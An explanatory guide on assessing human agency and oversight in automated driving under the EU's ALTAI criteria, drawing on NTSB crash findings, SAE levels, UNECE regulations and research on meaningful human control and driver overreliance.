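# How to assess human agency and oversight in automated driving: overreliance, stop buttons and human supervision

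## The assessment list and the terms an assessor needs

In automated driving, software steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle for long stretches of a trip. The term covers systems that hold a motorway lane while the driver watches, as well as taxis with nobody at the wheel. All of them still depend on people. Drivers supervise, passengers choose the destination and may want to get out early, staff follow fleets from a control room, and pedestrians must guess what an approaching car will do. "Human agency and oversight" is the European Union's heading for how much real control these people keep. Agency here is the ability to make one's own informed decisions when dealing with the car, and oversight is the ability to watch the system and step in.

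A person can be assigned to oversee a system without actually overseeing it. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into the back of a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had switched on BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and holds speed on mapped highways. Under the owner's manual, he was responsible for watching the road at all times, and a camera on the steering column checked where he was looking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the monitoring data for its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the centre screen and glanced at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The monitoring software rated him attentive throughout, with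 medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. It counted a driver as distracted only after he had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

The task left to this driver matters as much as where he was looking. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to react to a stopped car under most of the conditions present that night. So the driver was the only safeguard likely to work, and the manual did not state that the cruise control would ignore a stopped car at his speed. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was his failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed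 from overreliance. They listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

Making supervision someone's job does not guarantee effective oversight either. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test operator whose task was to watch an automated prototype was looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB established from in-car video that she looked up about one second before the car, travelling at 39 mph, hit and killed a pedestrian.

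### Where the eleven criteria come from

The European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines that named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, with human agency and oversight first, and attached a draft checklist. The Commission piloted the draft from June to December 2019, and the group drew on fifty in-depth interviews with companies, two public questionnaires and contributions to an online forum. The group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020.

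ALTAI covers every kind of AI system. Its questions on agency use examples such as recommender systems and predictive policing, so a car maker has to work out how they apply to a car. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) did this for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, which they believed was the first attempt of its kind. They gave every ALTAI criterion a code. The first requirement has eleven criteria, six on agency (CR1.1 to CR1.6) and five on oversight (CR1.7 to CR1.11). Neither document lists the people each criterion protects, so the right-hand column below gives those who would be harmed if it were not met.

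| Code | The question in plain words | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| CR1.1 | Does the system guide or take decisions that affect people or society? | Everyone in or near the car |
| CR1.2 | Could someone be unsure whether they are dealing with a human or a machine? | Passengers, pedestrians, other drivers |
| CR1.3 | Could users rely on the system beyond what it can do? | The supervising driver and anyone the car might hit |
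| CR1.4 | Could the system disturb a user's decisions in some other unintended way? | The driver or passenger who is deciding |
| CR1.5 | Does the system imitate social contact? | Occupants who talk to the car, pedestrians who read its signals |
| CR1.6 | Could it create attachment or addiction, or manipulate behaviour? | Regular users, children above all |
| CR1.7 | Is the system self-learning or autonomous, and which kind of human control applies? | Whoever carries the duty to oversee, and those who depend on that person |
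| CR1.8 | Have the overseers had specific training in overseeing? | Drivers, test operators, remote staff |
| CR1.9 | Can someone detect harmful effects and respond to them? | Occupants and other road users |
| CR1.10 | Is there a stop button or another way to abort safely? | Passengers, and people around the stopping car |
| CR1.11 | Do extra controls match the system's self-learning or autonomous nature? | Owners and road users after the software changes |

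The codes are useful for filing evidence, but assessors should work from the ALTAI wording because the labels omit some important parts of the questions. The label for CR1.10 is "Stop button", while ALTAI asks for a stop button or a procedure "to safely abort an operation when needed". A button that leaves the car standing in a live lane would fit the label but not abort the operation safely. The label for CR1.3 omits ALTAI's follow-up question on whether the developer has procedures to prevent overreliance.

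Also, some of the eleven items are not pass-or-fail tests. The answer to CR1.1 is always yes, because any car on a public road affects people. For CR1.7, the assessor classifies the human as in the loop, on the loop or in command, in order of decreasing involvement in single decisions. The assessor can choose the wrong class, but no class counts as a failure.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez define agency as a feeling of control over actions and their consequences, and they warn that people can feel in control when they are not. They give the example of a placebo button at a pedestrian crossing, which keeps people from stepping out because they feel in charge. Passengers would rate such a button well in a survey. For an assessor, felt agency is therefore evidence only about acceptance and likely misuse, not about real control.

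They also say that the people on the list can have opposing interests. A pedestrian who knows that an automated car will always stop can walk out in front of it at no perceived risk, leaving the passengers waiting. A design that gives one group more control may take it from another, so "the user" is too vague an entry in the column for who benefits.

### The driving terms

The vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. Fernández Llorca and Gómez present the definitions from the 2021 version.

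Most of the other terms build on the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does in real time to get a vehicle through traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, and watching for and reacting to objects and events. The task includes braking for a cyclist, but not choosing the airport as a destination or picking a route that avoids tolls. In principle, the user chooses the destination and route at every level of automation, so a passenger in a driverless taxi still has some agency to protect.

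The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. BlueCruise's hands-free mode needs a mapped, limited-access highway with visible lane markings on both sides, and works only up to 80 mph. The manufacturer sets these limits, and an assessor should ask why it chose them. BlueCruise's domain included roadworks that lowered the speed limit but did not close or narrow a lane. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode went through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and hit two stopped cars, killing both of their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol, but NTSB also faulted the design for permitting that speed.

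The *SAE levels* say who does which part of the driving task, and who catches the failures:

- At Level 0 the human drives, perhaps with safety systems that cut in for a moment, such as emergency braking.
- At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. Adaptive cruise control is the usual example.
- At Level 2 it does both, and the human watches the road and corrects the system throughout. BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are Level 2, whether or not the hands are on the wheel.
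- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, but a human must take over on request. A traffic-jam pilot that hands back control when the jam clears is a typical case.
- At Level 4 the system also copes with its own failures, within its domain. Driverless taxis and automatic valet parking belong here.
- Level 5 is Level 4 with no limits on conditions, and no such system exists.

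A level describes a feature in given conditions. The same car may park itself at Level 4 and cruise at Level 2, and a parking system may be Level 4 by day and Level 3 at night. A single level therefore doesn't describe a whole car well, and brochures that give one deserve suspicion.

The *fallback user* is the person in a Level 3 car who may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. This could be someone reading e-mail in the traffic jam, but not someone asleep on the back seat, since no request would reach them in time. The definition also expects the fallback user to respond to evident failures of the vehicle. Fernández Llorca and Gómez infer that in practice the user must keep up part of the watching without waiting for a request, which conflicts with the promise that makes Level 3 attractive, that the user may stop watching. They call Level 3 "perhaps necessary, but not desirable"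 as a step towards higher levels.

The last term is the *minimal risk condition*, the state to which the user or the system brings a car when the trip cannot or should not continue. A driverless taxi that loses a sensor and pulls over to the kerb has reached one. The UN rules adopted in 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), a May 2026 drafting paper, substitutes this term for an older phrase. The SAE definition does not say how much risk may remain. This omission matters because a car stopped in the centre lane of a fast road at night, like the Honda in San Antonio, is stable but in great danger.

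### What force the list has

ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment tool, and organisations may choose the questions that suit their system and add others. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. A completed ALTAI shows that the manufacturer asked itself the questions, but not that its answers are true. The list has no pass mark, prescribed tests or outside examiner. It recommends that a mixed team fill it in, including developers, legal staff and the people who will work with the system, and that an assessment of effects on fundamental rights come first.

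In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the ALTAI questions to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians. SMIRK's radar detects anything the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks a camera image for a pedestrian, and a "safety cage" rejects images too unlike the network's training data. The team worked through the questions on behalf of an imaginary supplier, Company X, that builds the system for a car maker.

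Three of the eleven criteria were judged not applicable: confusion between human and machine (CR1.2), simulated social contact (CR1.5), and attachment or manipulation (CR1.6). This is sensible for a component supplier, because a driver deals with the car as a whole, in which dozens of subsystems share one dashboard, and an emergency brake doesn't converse with anyone. But once the car maker adds a voice assistant or a remote operator, the three criteria apply to the vehicle, so an assessor who finds "not applicable" in the supplier's file should check the car maker's. Borg and colleagues make a similar point about overreliance, which they did find applicable. They proposed a dashboard light to show when SMIRK is inside its operational design domain, but left the decision to the car maker.

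Some of the team's other answers are more troubling. SMIRK has no procedure for aborting a braking decision, and the team answered the stop-button question by stressing training for the supplier's developers. That may be the best anyone can do for a decision that takes a fraction of a second, but it moves oversight from the person in the car to an engineer who sees the data afterwards, and two of the four planned versions would send no data. The hazard analysis ranked needless braking above missed pedestrians because a human driver can brake when SMIRK fails. This assumes an attentive driver, which was not the case in San Antonio. The paper also places SMIRK at Level 2, although under the SAE definitions a car whose only automation is emergency braking is at Level 0. These problems don't invalidate the study, which is presented as illustrative and was written by people close to the project.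 But they show that a conscientious team can easily write a plausible answer to every question without testing a single driver.

Borg and colleagues' conclusion that suitable safety and security certificates would be enough for ALTAI is therefore hard to accept for the agency criteria. Fernández Llorca and Gómez noted in the same year that the new safety tests for automated driving lacked scenarios for human agency and oversight. Borg and colleagues also asked for versions of ALTAI for particular industries and for each stage of development, and these requests seem likely to stay relevant longer than their conclusion about certificates.

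### The binding rules in December 2026

Legally binding rules come mainly from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It makes rules for new vehicles under two treaties. Members of the 1958 Agreement, including the EU, Britain and Japan, approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes the United States, Canada and China. Its members agree on global technical regulations, which each then adopts into national law through its own process.

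The rule for Level 2 is UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, under the 1958 Agreement. The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) reports that in June 2024 the chair of the responsible working party expected it to take effect that September, and it has been in force since then. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible and the system must monitor the driver's engagement. UN regulations change through numbered series of amendments, so an assessor should ask which series a car was approved under. The regulation did not apply to the Ford in San Antonio, because the crash happened before it took effect and the United States is not a party to the 1958 Agreement. The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 systems. NTSB has recommended one but cannot impose it.

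On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted requirements for Level 3 and above. It passed identical requirements in two votes, one for each treaty, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, back their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, record safety data, and keep monitoring and reporting after sale. The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The requirements also cover the fallback user's readiness and the handover of control.

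Reports conflict on the starting date, probably because there are two treaties. UN News expected entry into force in about a month, while the working party's secretary, Francois Guichard, gave January 2027 in the CTV News story.

The text under the 1998 Agreement is the global technical regulation. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones expected it to take effect about a month after formal notification, but notes that nothing becomes enforceable until each country completes its own rulemaking. Canada consulted on the draft in spring 2026. China is writing mandatory national standards on top of it, with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and stronger provisions on user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

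The text under the 1958 Agreement is to become UN Regulation 185. It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027, it will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. Adoption looks likely because the EU, Japan and Britain support it, but in December 2026 the regulation is still a draft, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. The working party is also preparing guidance on the evidence the new requirements call for. A restructured draft of the guidance was due at its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

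The EU has a separate law for vehicles that need no driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving their automated driving systems. It is in force as amended, and the current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026.

The EU's AI Act also affects cars indirectly through this regulation. The Act, in force since August 2024, lists the vehicle approval laws in Section B of its Annex I, and its Article 2(2) exempts products under those laws from nearly all of its provisions. The main provision that remains for cars is Article 109, which amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical rules for AI safety components. Manufacturers must comply with the resulting vehicle rules, and the Act's timetable for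 high-risk systems sets no deadline for them.

Article 14, on human oversight, is one of those requirements. People must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the human tendency to rely on a system's output automatically, and to disregard or override that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button, or a similar procedure, that halts it in a safe state.

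Article 14 is stricter than ALTAI on stopping, because it specifies the state in which the system must end up. It is arguably weaker on overreliance, because it calls for overseers to remain aware of the tendency, whereas ALTAI calls for the developer to have procedures that prevent it. Awareness is weak protection for a driver at 75 mph with a navigation screen beside him. Neither text gives an assessor grounds to refuse a car approval, so the assessor has to find a corresponding clause in the vehicle rules. If there is none, the finding is a criticism of the design and not a breach of the law.

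## Deciding which humans oversee the car and in what way

Before testing anything, an assessor has to know whose control is under test. CR1.7 puts this as a multiple-choice question: is the system self-learning or autonomous, and does a human in the loop, on the loop or in command oversee it? The developer ticks as many boxes as apply. The High-Level Expert Group on AI defines the three kinds of oversight by what people are able to do:

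- Human-in-the-loop means that a human can step in during "every decision cycle of the system".
- Human-on-the-loop means "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with monitoring while it operates.
- Human-in-command means "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. That can include deciding not to use it, or keeping the power to override it.

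Fernández Llorca and Gómez took their definitions from research on human-machine interaction, where the categories depend more on what the machine does. A machine with a human in the loop works on some tasks for a while, then waits for a command before continuing. A machine with a human on the loop works independently under a supervisor who can intervene if it fails. When the human is out of the loop, the machine makes every decision and nobody counts as its operator. Fernández Llorca and Gómez place the driver at SAE Levels 1 and 2 in the loop, the fallback user at Level 3 on the loop, and the passenger at Levels 4 and 5 out of the loop.

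### Where the definitions conflict

The two schemes share labels, so a manufacturer can take a word from one and its meaning from the other without anybody noticing.

Sources disagree about whether the driver of a hands-off Level 2 car is in the loop or on the loop. The Ford in San Antonio kept steering without commands while its driver looked at the centre screen. By the human-factors definitions, such a driver is a monitor and therefore on the loop, even though Fernández Llorca and Gómez place Level 2 drivers in the loop. ALTAI's wording puts him in the loop, at least on paper, because he could brake or steer at any moment. Under that wording he can't be on the loop, because drivers have no part in the design cycle. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sorts cars by who drives and who intervenes, and says a car that drives itself while a licensed safety driver stands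 ready to override it has a human on the loop.

Driving software renews its decisions many times a second, so no driver could approve each one. For a car, the phrase "every decision cycle" can therefore only mean that a person can override the software at any time, and having that power does not show that anyone is using it.

The label "on the loop" fits Level 3 poorly because it implies monitoring, and a Level 3 fallback user need not watch the road. Fernández Llorca and Gómez can use it only because they think the user's attention must in practice be "almost permanent", and they may be right about what safe use requires. But a manufacturer contradicts itself if it selects "on the loop" for its Level 3 customers while advertising time for e-mail, and the assessor should ask which of the two it means.

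In a driverless taxi, only the passenger is "out of the loop". Remote staff answer the taxi's requests, and a company decides whether the fleet operates. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an operator who watches an autonomous vehicle remotely and steps in only in emergencies to illustrate a human on the loop. This is compatible with the Joint Research Centre's table because the two describe different people. The passenger also keeps some control. Fernández Llorca and Gómez list choosing the destination, changing the route and asking for a stop as soon as possible, and perhaps telling the car not to overtake or to wait longer at a junction.

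ALTAI has no box for "out of the loop", and the Joint Research Centre's scheme has none for "in command". There is also no agreed ranking of the labels by strength. Kowald and colleagues rank human-in-command as the greatest degree of involvement, but their example is a regulator that writes ethical guidelines for healthcare AI and never sees a patient. That regulator would rank last if the measure were involvement in individual decisions. An entry for CR1.7 should therefore give the definition used and the name or job title of the person it refers to.

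### Is a pedestrian "on the loop"?

Fernández Llorca and Gómez also conclude that pedestrians and other road users act as humans on the loop. When someone steps into the road away from a crossing, a driverless car changes its planned path by braking or steering, and they treat this as a direct intervention in the car's decision-making.

The claim contradicts their own definition of a human on the loop as someone who can interfere if the system fails. A pedestrian can make the car brake only if its sensors detect her and its software predicts her path. If either fails, she has no other way to stop the car, as the 2018 death in Tempe showed. Making the car brake in this way does not make her an overseer, since a parked lorry does the same.

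ALTAI's next criterion, CR1.8, is whether the overseers have had specific training in overseeing. Pedestrians have no such training, and nobody could give it to them. Listing them under CR1.7 would add a safeguard only on paper and shift part of the duty to prevent a collision onto the person whom the car might hit. The claim is right that people outside the car affect its behaviour and have interests that should be respected. Those are reasons to protect them and to list them in the file as people affected by the system.

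### Going through the decisions one by one

Since one word can't describe everybody's control over a car, it is better to start from the decisions. Five are usually enough: where to go, which route to take, which manoeuvre to make, what to do in an emergency, and whether to run the service at all. For each, the assessor names the human who is supposed to decide, and then asks four things about that person:

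- Information: does this person know what the car is doing, and what it cannot do?
- Authority: will the car, and the company behind it, act on this person's decision?
- Ability: does this person have the skill, the controls and the alertness to carry the decision out?
- Time: can this person still change the outcome at the moment when the need becomes visible?

The questions follow from a rule that Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopted from earlier work on human-machine systems. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and should have authority only over what they are able to do:

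responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count information and time as parts of ability. A car limits what its occupant can do if it has no steering wheel or warns only at the last second. It helps to audit the parts separately because each needs its own evidence. An override test on a track can establish authority, but it doesn't test whether an ordinary driver would notice the danger.

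They illustrate the rule with an imaginary car that needs no hands on the wheel and has no driver monitoring. Its driver must supervise throughout, although the manufacturer advertises whole trips without intervention. They call the car "conditionally automated", the SAE name for Level 3, but the need for constant supervision makes it Level 2. Assessors will find the same mistake in suppliers' documents. The driver has complete authority because he can accelerate, brake, steer or take over whenever he likes. But he may lose track of the traffic, and his driving skill may decline after long disuse, leaving him unable to exercise that authority.

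In the San Antonio crash, too, the driver had the authority to brake but lacked the information he needed, because he was looking at the screen and the manual omitted the relevant limit. Any time he had to brake passed while he was looking away. An entry reading "driver can override at any time" would have been true but would have left out these problems.

The table applies the procedure to typical versions of four designs. The word in brackets identifies the question most likely to get a "no", so it is the one to test first.

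| Decision | Hands-off Level 2 | Level 3 on a motorway | Driverless taxi with remote assistance | Remotely driven car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Driver | Fallback user | Passenger, within the service area | Passenger or customer, through the remote driver |
| Route | Driver | Fallback user | Nobody by default; passenger if the app allows changes (authority) | Remote driver or control room |
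| Manoeuvre | Driver (information) | Nobody, unless the user chooses to take over | Nobody by default; remote assistant when the car asks (information) | Remote driver (information) |
| Emergency response | Driver (time) | Nobody at first; fallback user after a takeover request (ability, time) | Nobody in the first seconds; remote staff afterwards (time) | Remote driver; nobody if the link fails (time) |
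| Whether to run the service | Driver for each trip; manufacturer for all cars | Fallback user for each trip; manufacturer for all cars | Fleet operator | Operating company |
| Entry for CR1.7, in ALTAI's terms | Driver in the loop and in command of use; manufacturer on the loop | Fallback user in command of use; manufacturer on the loop | Fleet operator in command; developer and remote staff on the loop | Remote driver in the loop; operating company in command |

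"Nobody" is an acceptable answer when no human could react in time, such as when a child runs out in front of a driverless taxi. It is more honest to leave that cell empty and ask for evidence that the software can handle the situation. Assessors should check for names entered only as a formality. A remote assistant who advises the car on how to pass a blocked lane can influence that manoeuvre, but not a collision half a second away. Whether the assistant really makes even the slower decisions depends on how many cars one person can follow and how much delay the connection adds. The Level 3 column likewise depends on takeover times, which vary with what the user was doing when the car asked them to take over.

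Where a cell holds two names, the assessor should find out whose decision prevails. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of a driver who believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, so in effect neither is. A similar problem can arise in a taxi when a passenger asks to stop just after a remote assistant has confirmed that the car may go on.

Developers easily forget the row on running the service, because nobody in the car has that role. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) says that vehicle designers and governments must play their part, as well as drivers and occupants. The Philadelphia crash shows why, because a driver could switch off BlueCruise for himself in a work zone, but only the manufacturer could withdraw it there for everyone.

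### Meaningful human control

A person can pass all four questions and still have little real control, for instance because the car serves the wrong aims or because nobody feels answerable for it. Philosophers discuss this problem under the name *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded that humans keep such control over lethal force without agreeing on what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it and used automated driving as its first civilian case.

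They start from the premise that being in the loop isn't enough. They borrow the example of an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. This operator has a causal role, and may be indispensable, but has neither the information nor the options to control the outcome. Other people have the means to intervene but cannot respond properly under the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do.

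For their positive account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the process, so that a car, its software and the people around it can be judged together.

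The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons bear on. The test is counterfactual, after Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system must get the right result, and it would also have to behave differently if the relevant facts were different. An image classifier, for example, fails this test if it distinguishes wolves from huskies almost without error but does so by detecting snow in the background, because it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

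BlueCruise's driver monitoring had a similar fault. A monitor should report that the driver is watching the road when that is true and not when it is false. In San Antonio, the driver was not watching the road for almost all of the last five seconds, yet the software reported the opposite because it measured the length of each unbroken look away. A test for this fault needs two trials that differ only in whether the driver is watching the road.

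The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be. The reasons of legislators and designers may outweigh the driver's. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the system should obey all the traffic rules and follow some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's own interpretation of them. The car that sped through the Philadelphia work zone does not meet this standard, even if its driver was content with the speed. Changing the surroundings can also help a vehicle meet the condition. For example, a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still meet it in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

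The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system is in a position to know its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. In the paper's military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Even if everyone acts in good faith, there is a gap in responsibility because no single person meets both requirements.

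Level 2 driving can have the same gap. In San Antonio, Ford knew what its cruise control would ignore, but the driver was responsible for watching the road and had a manual that did not mention this limitation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly hard. By that standard, an omission in the manual is a defect in human control as well as in the documentation.

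### Attempts to measure it in driving

Most later work has tried to define "reasons" in terms engineers can use. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, describes four layers, from the least to the most directly involved in controlling the car: moral reasons such as respecting regulations, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the system meets the condition on that point by making one the driver finds smooth. Expert interviews in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) support these layers and add that several reasons usually bear on one manoeuvre. *CARE Drive* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating whether driving software built on vision-language models,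 which take in both images and text, responds to human reasons.

The most direct attempt to measure the driver's side is a simulator experiment by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road. They could steer but had no pedals, and the speed was fixed at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated trials, the software failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning and steered towards a collision. In half the trials, driver and software turned the wheel together, each sensing the other's force (haptic shared control). In the other half, the software steered alone until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough to take over (traded control). After every trial, participants rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they had felt in control, responsible and understood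 by the car.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control and left the motorcyclist more room. The ratings are harder to interpret. George and colleagues predicted fifteen links between ratings and behaviour, but the data confirmed only one. The more the driver's steering conflicted with the software's, the less the driver felt understood. The car was following a pre-recorded path and had no understanding of the driver. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering can produce a feeling of mutual understanding where there is none.

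They had also expected quick reactions to go with a stronger feeling of control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings (p = 0.014). Complacency does not explain this well, because shared control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. Perhaps a late correction has to be larger, and so feels more like control. Because fifteen predictions were tested, a result at that level could also be chance, and it needs repeating in a larger and more varied group. Still, it is a good reason not to accept a satisfaction survey as proof of oversight.

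George and colleagues turn their design into a general procedure. The tester picks a situation in which the human and the software want different things, decides which aspects of control are at stake, derives questions and driving measurements from them, and uses both together. They suggest that manufacturers could use the results in the safety case for an approval. That seems reasonable for comparing two interfaces, provided the argument rests mainly on the behavioural measurements. They state that feeling in control does not prove that the conditions for control are met.

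Tracing is harder to measure than tracking. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes that driving data can capture aspects of tracking in particular events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. Steering data only records what the driver did, so evidence of whether anyone understood the system and expected to answer for it has to come from interviews, training records and the manufacturer's files.

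### Whether the idea is too vague to audit

Critics object that no auditor could apply the concept of meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report criticisms that it is ill-defined, ignores the operational context and gives designers no concrete guidance. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to remove an ambiguity in the concept before it is put into practice. The deepest difficulty is that meaningful human control is, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede, "context- and norm-dependent". Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The passenger wants to get on, the cyclist wants room, and the law forbids crossing the line. Two auditors could agree on every measurement of what the car did next and still disagree about whether it tracked the relevant reasons, because they disagree about which reasons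 were relevant.

One reply is to settle that question in advance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a "moral operational design domain", a written account of what the system ought and ought not to do, alongside the usual account of the conditions it can handle. An auditor can then compare the car's behaviour with the document. This helps, although Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the boundaries will stay blurred and that checking them takes deliberation rather than a simple yes or no. Suryana concedes more, treating meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, "not an end-state", and predicting that nobody will ever declare a system fully under such control.

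The whole field has this problem, but that doesn't help someone who has to sign an assessment. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found few surveys with developed evaluation criteria for any of the seven EU requirements except fairness.

The objection succeeds against "under meaningful human control" as a verdict, and an assessor should not write that phrase in a conclusion. It has much less force against the questions the theory supplies. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require a link in both directions between people and the system's actions. People who make a morally weighty decision must know at the time that they are responsible for it, and it must be easy to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it. An auditor can check this by sampling design choices and seeing whether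 the manufacturer can produce a record of each one and the person who approved it. For BlueCruise's five-second threshold for distraction, for example, the auditor can ask who approved the figure, what that person knew about short glances back to the road, and whether they understood that they would have to answer for it.

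## Measuring whether drivers rely on the system too much

In a Level 2 car, the driver can overrule the software at any moment. CR1.3 concerns whether drivers do so when necessary. Overreliance means depending on a system beyond what it can do, so that its failures go uncorrected. To establish overreliance, an assessor needs evidence that the system could not handle a situation, that the driver left the situation to the system, and that the driver would have acted in a car without it. Drivers without any assistance also read messages and run into stopped cars, so a missed hazard is weak evidence of overreliance unless the assessor knows how often unassisted drivers miss the same hazard.

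### What overreliance is not

Much of the vocabulary comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). It uses "misuse" for overreliance, "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, and "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people left in it. By these definitions, a driver can misuse a system innocently but cannot abuse it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the rule for Level 2 systems, applies both words to drivers. An assessor should find out which sense a manufacturer's file follows, because "we found no misuse" may only mean that no driver deliberately tricked the system, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel.

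Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something a person does. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. A driver may trust a car completely and still watch the road out of habit, or distrust it and look at the phone anyway. Lee and See judge trust by its *calibration*, or how well it matches what the system can do, so high trust is a problem only when it exceeds the system's abilities.

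Complacency is supervising less than the situation requires because the system has worked well so far. It persists because it usually has no consequences. Distraction means the driver's attention is elsewhere, for whatever reason, and it occurs in every kind of car. A driver who deliberately misuses the system, for example by defeating the hand sensor with a weight, may know exactly what it cannot do. The remedy depends on which of these problems is present. Better information might help a driver who believes the car will brake for a stationary lorry, but it would not stop a driver from deliberately defeating the sensor.

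Underreliance is also a problem, because a driver who switches off a working function, or overrides the steering during a correct manoeuvre, loses whatever safety the function offers. If an assessor counts only errors of overreliance, a system that people dislike and never turn on will get the best score.

### Why a better system can make it worse

Drivers whose car drifts out of its lane every few minutes keep correcting it and know that they must, but drivers whose car goes wrong once a year have no such practice and no recent reminder. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that the better the system is, the more likely the driver is to trust it always to work and to supervise it less over time, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

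Drivers' declining attention can cancel out the safety benefit of better software, as some invented figures show. Suppose a system mishandles 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres, and its drivers, who are used to correcting it, miss 2% of them, so two go uncorrected. An improved version mishandles only 10, but its drivers have not had to step in for months and now miss 20%, so two still go uncorrected. The manufacturer could truthfully report a tenfold improvement in the software even though the road was no safer. Nobody knows how steeply real drivers' attention falls as a system improves, and better software may well make driving safer overall. But the results of testing drivers with last year's software don't carry over to this year's version.

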